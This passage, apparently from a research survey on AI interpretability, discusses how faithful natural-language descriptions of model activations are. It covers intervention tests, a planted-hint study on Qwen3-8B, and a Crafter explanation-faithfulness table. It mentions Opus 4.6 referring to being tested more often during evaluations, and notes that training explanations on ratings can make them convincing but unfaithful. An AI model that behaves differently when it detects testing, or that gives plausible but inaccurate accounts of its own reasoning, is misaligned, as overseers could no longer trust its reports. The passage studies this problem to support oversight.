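Šekrst and Geld anticipate this argument, replying that the edit may have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. The edit would then show that the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. This is a fair objection to the word "belief", but the edit still tested a prediction about behaviour that could have failed, which is the kind of test they ask for.

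Their objection is harder to answer for the uses that matter most to safety. During evaluations, for instance, descriptions of Opus 4.6 mention being tested more often than they do in ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the underlying state might track how artificial a prompt looks rather than a belief about being tested. An ordinary model has no planted answer to check the description against. They recommend printing identifying and characterising claims in separate fields, and marking the characterising claims as hypotheses until someone has tested them by intervention.

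In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a test for one claim of the second kind. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If the model answered the last question wrongly, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. A judge then read the description of the activation at the last square and guessed whether the mark had misled the model. In an earlier test, Fraser-Taliente's team had checked only whether the descriptions stated that the marks were on correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

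Scores on the new test rose early in training but then stopped improving, even when Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from more layers and earlier words. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that such descriptions were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This fits the view that descriptions identify states without explaining them. But Bazzani and Mossing suggest another reason, that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise, in which case a better training score wouldn't help.

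### Fluent explanations and trained explanations

The main tests for images also apply to text. Deleting the word "Pixar" from a text is like hiding the road in an image, and planting a hint in a text is like planting a watermark in an image. Human marks have the same limit in both settings.

A written explanation, however, has no peak to check against a human-drawn box. A saliency map that highlights the wrong part of a picture looks odd to some readers, but a false sentence can read as well as a true one. People can find a written explanation convincing without comparing it with any annotation, so plausibility is easier to achieve and harder to tell apart from faithfulness.

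Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, measured fluency and faithfulness separately. They used language models to explain the decisions of programs that play Crafter, a survival game. To score an explanation, they had another language model derive five predictions from it, such as "if the player had no iron, the program would do something else". They then edited the game and ran the program to see which predictions came true.

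| Explanation | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Language model on its own | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Language model with explanation tools | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| The same, asked to reconsider its draft | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| The same, with claims tested on the program | 0.97 | 0.46 |

Putting the tools' output into good English made the explanations far more readable but no more faithful. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft didn't make them more faithful either. Faithfulness rose only when the system tested its claims by editing the game and running the program, then dropped or rewrote those that failed. The scores are best for comparing methods, because each explanation is tested on predictions derived from its own claims, and a cautious explanation may get easier ones.

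Another difference from images is that developers can train a language model's explanations directly. Grad-CAM computes its maps with a fixed formula, so training can change them only by changing the classifier. A language model's explanation of itself is part of its output, which developers commonly train on human ratings. Raters can see whether an explanation is clear and sensible, but usually not whether it matches the model's computation, so this training can make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate.

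Rewarding accuracy directly is better, but it only works for claims that someone can check. Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims about the text and penalizing false ones. But when they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they did it only briefly at the end of training. Rewarding correct claims about the model's reasoning would require a way to grade them, such as removing the hint and checking whether the answer changes.
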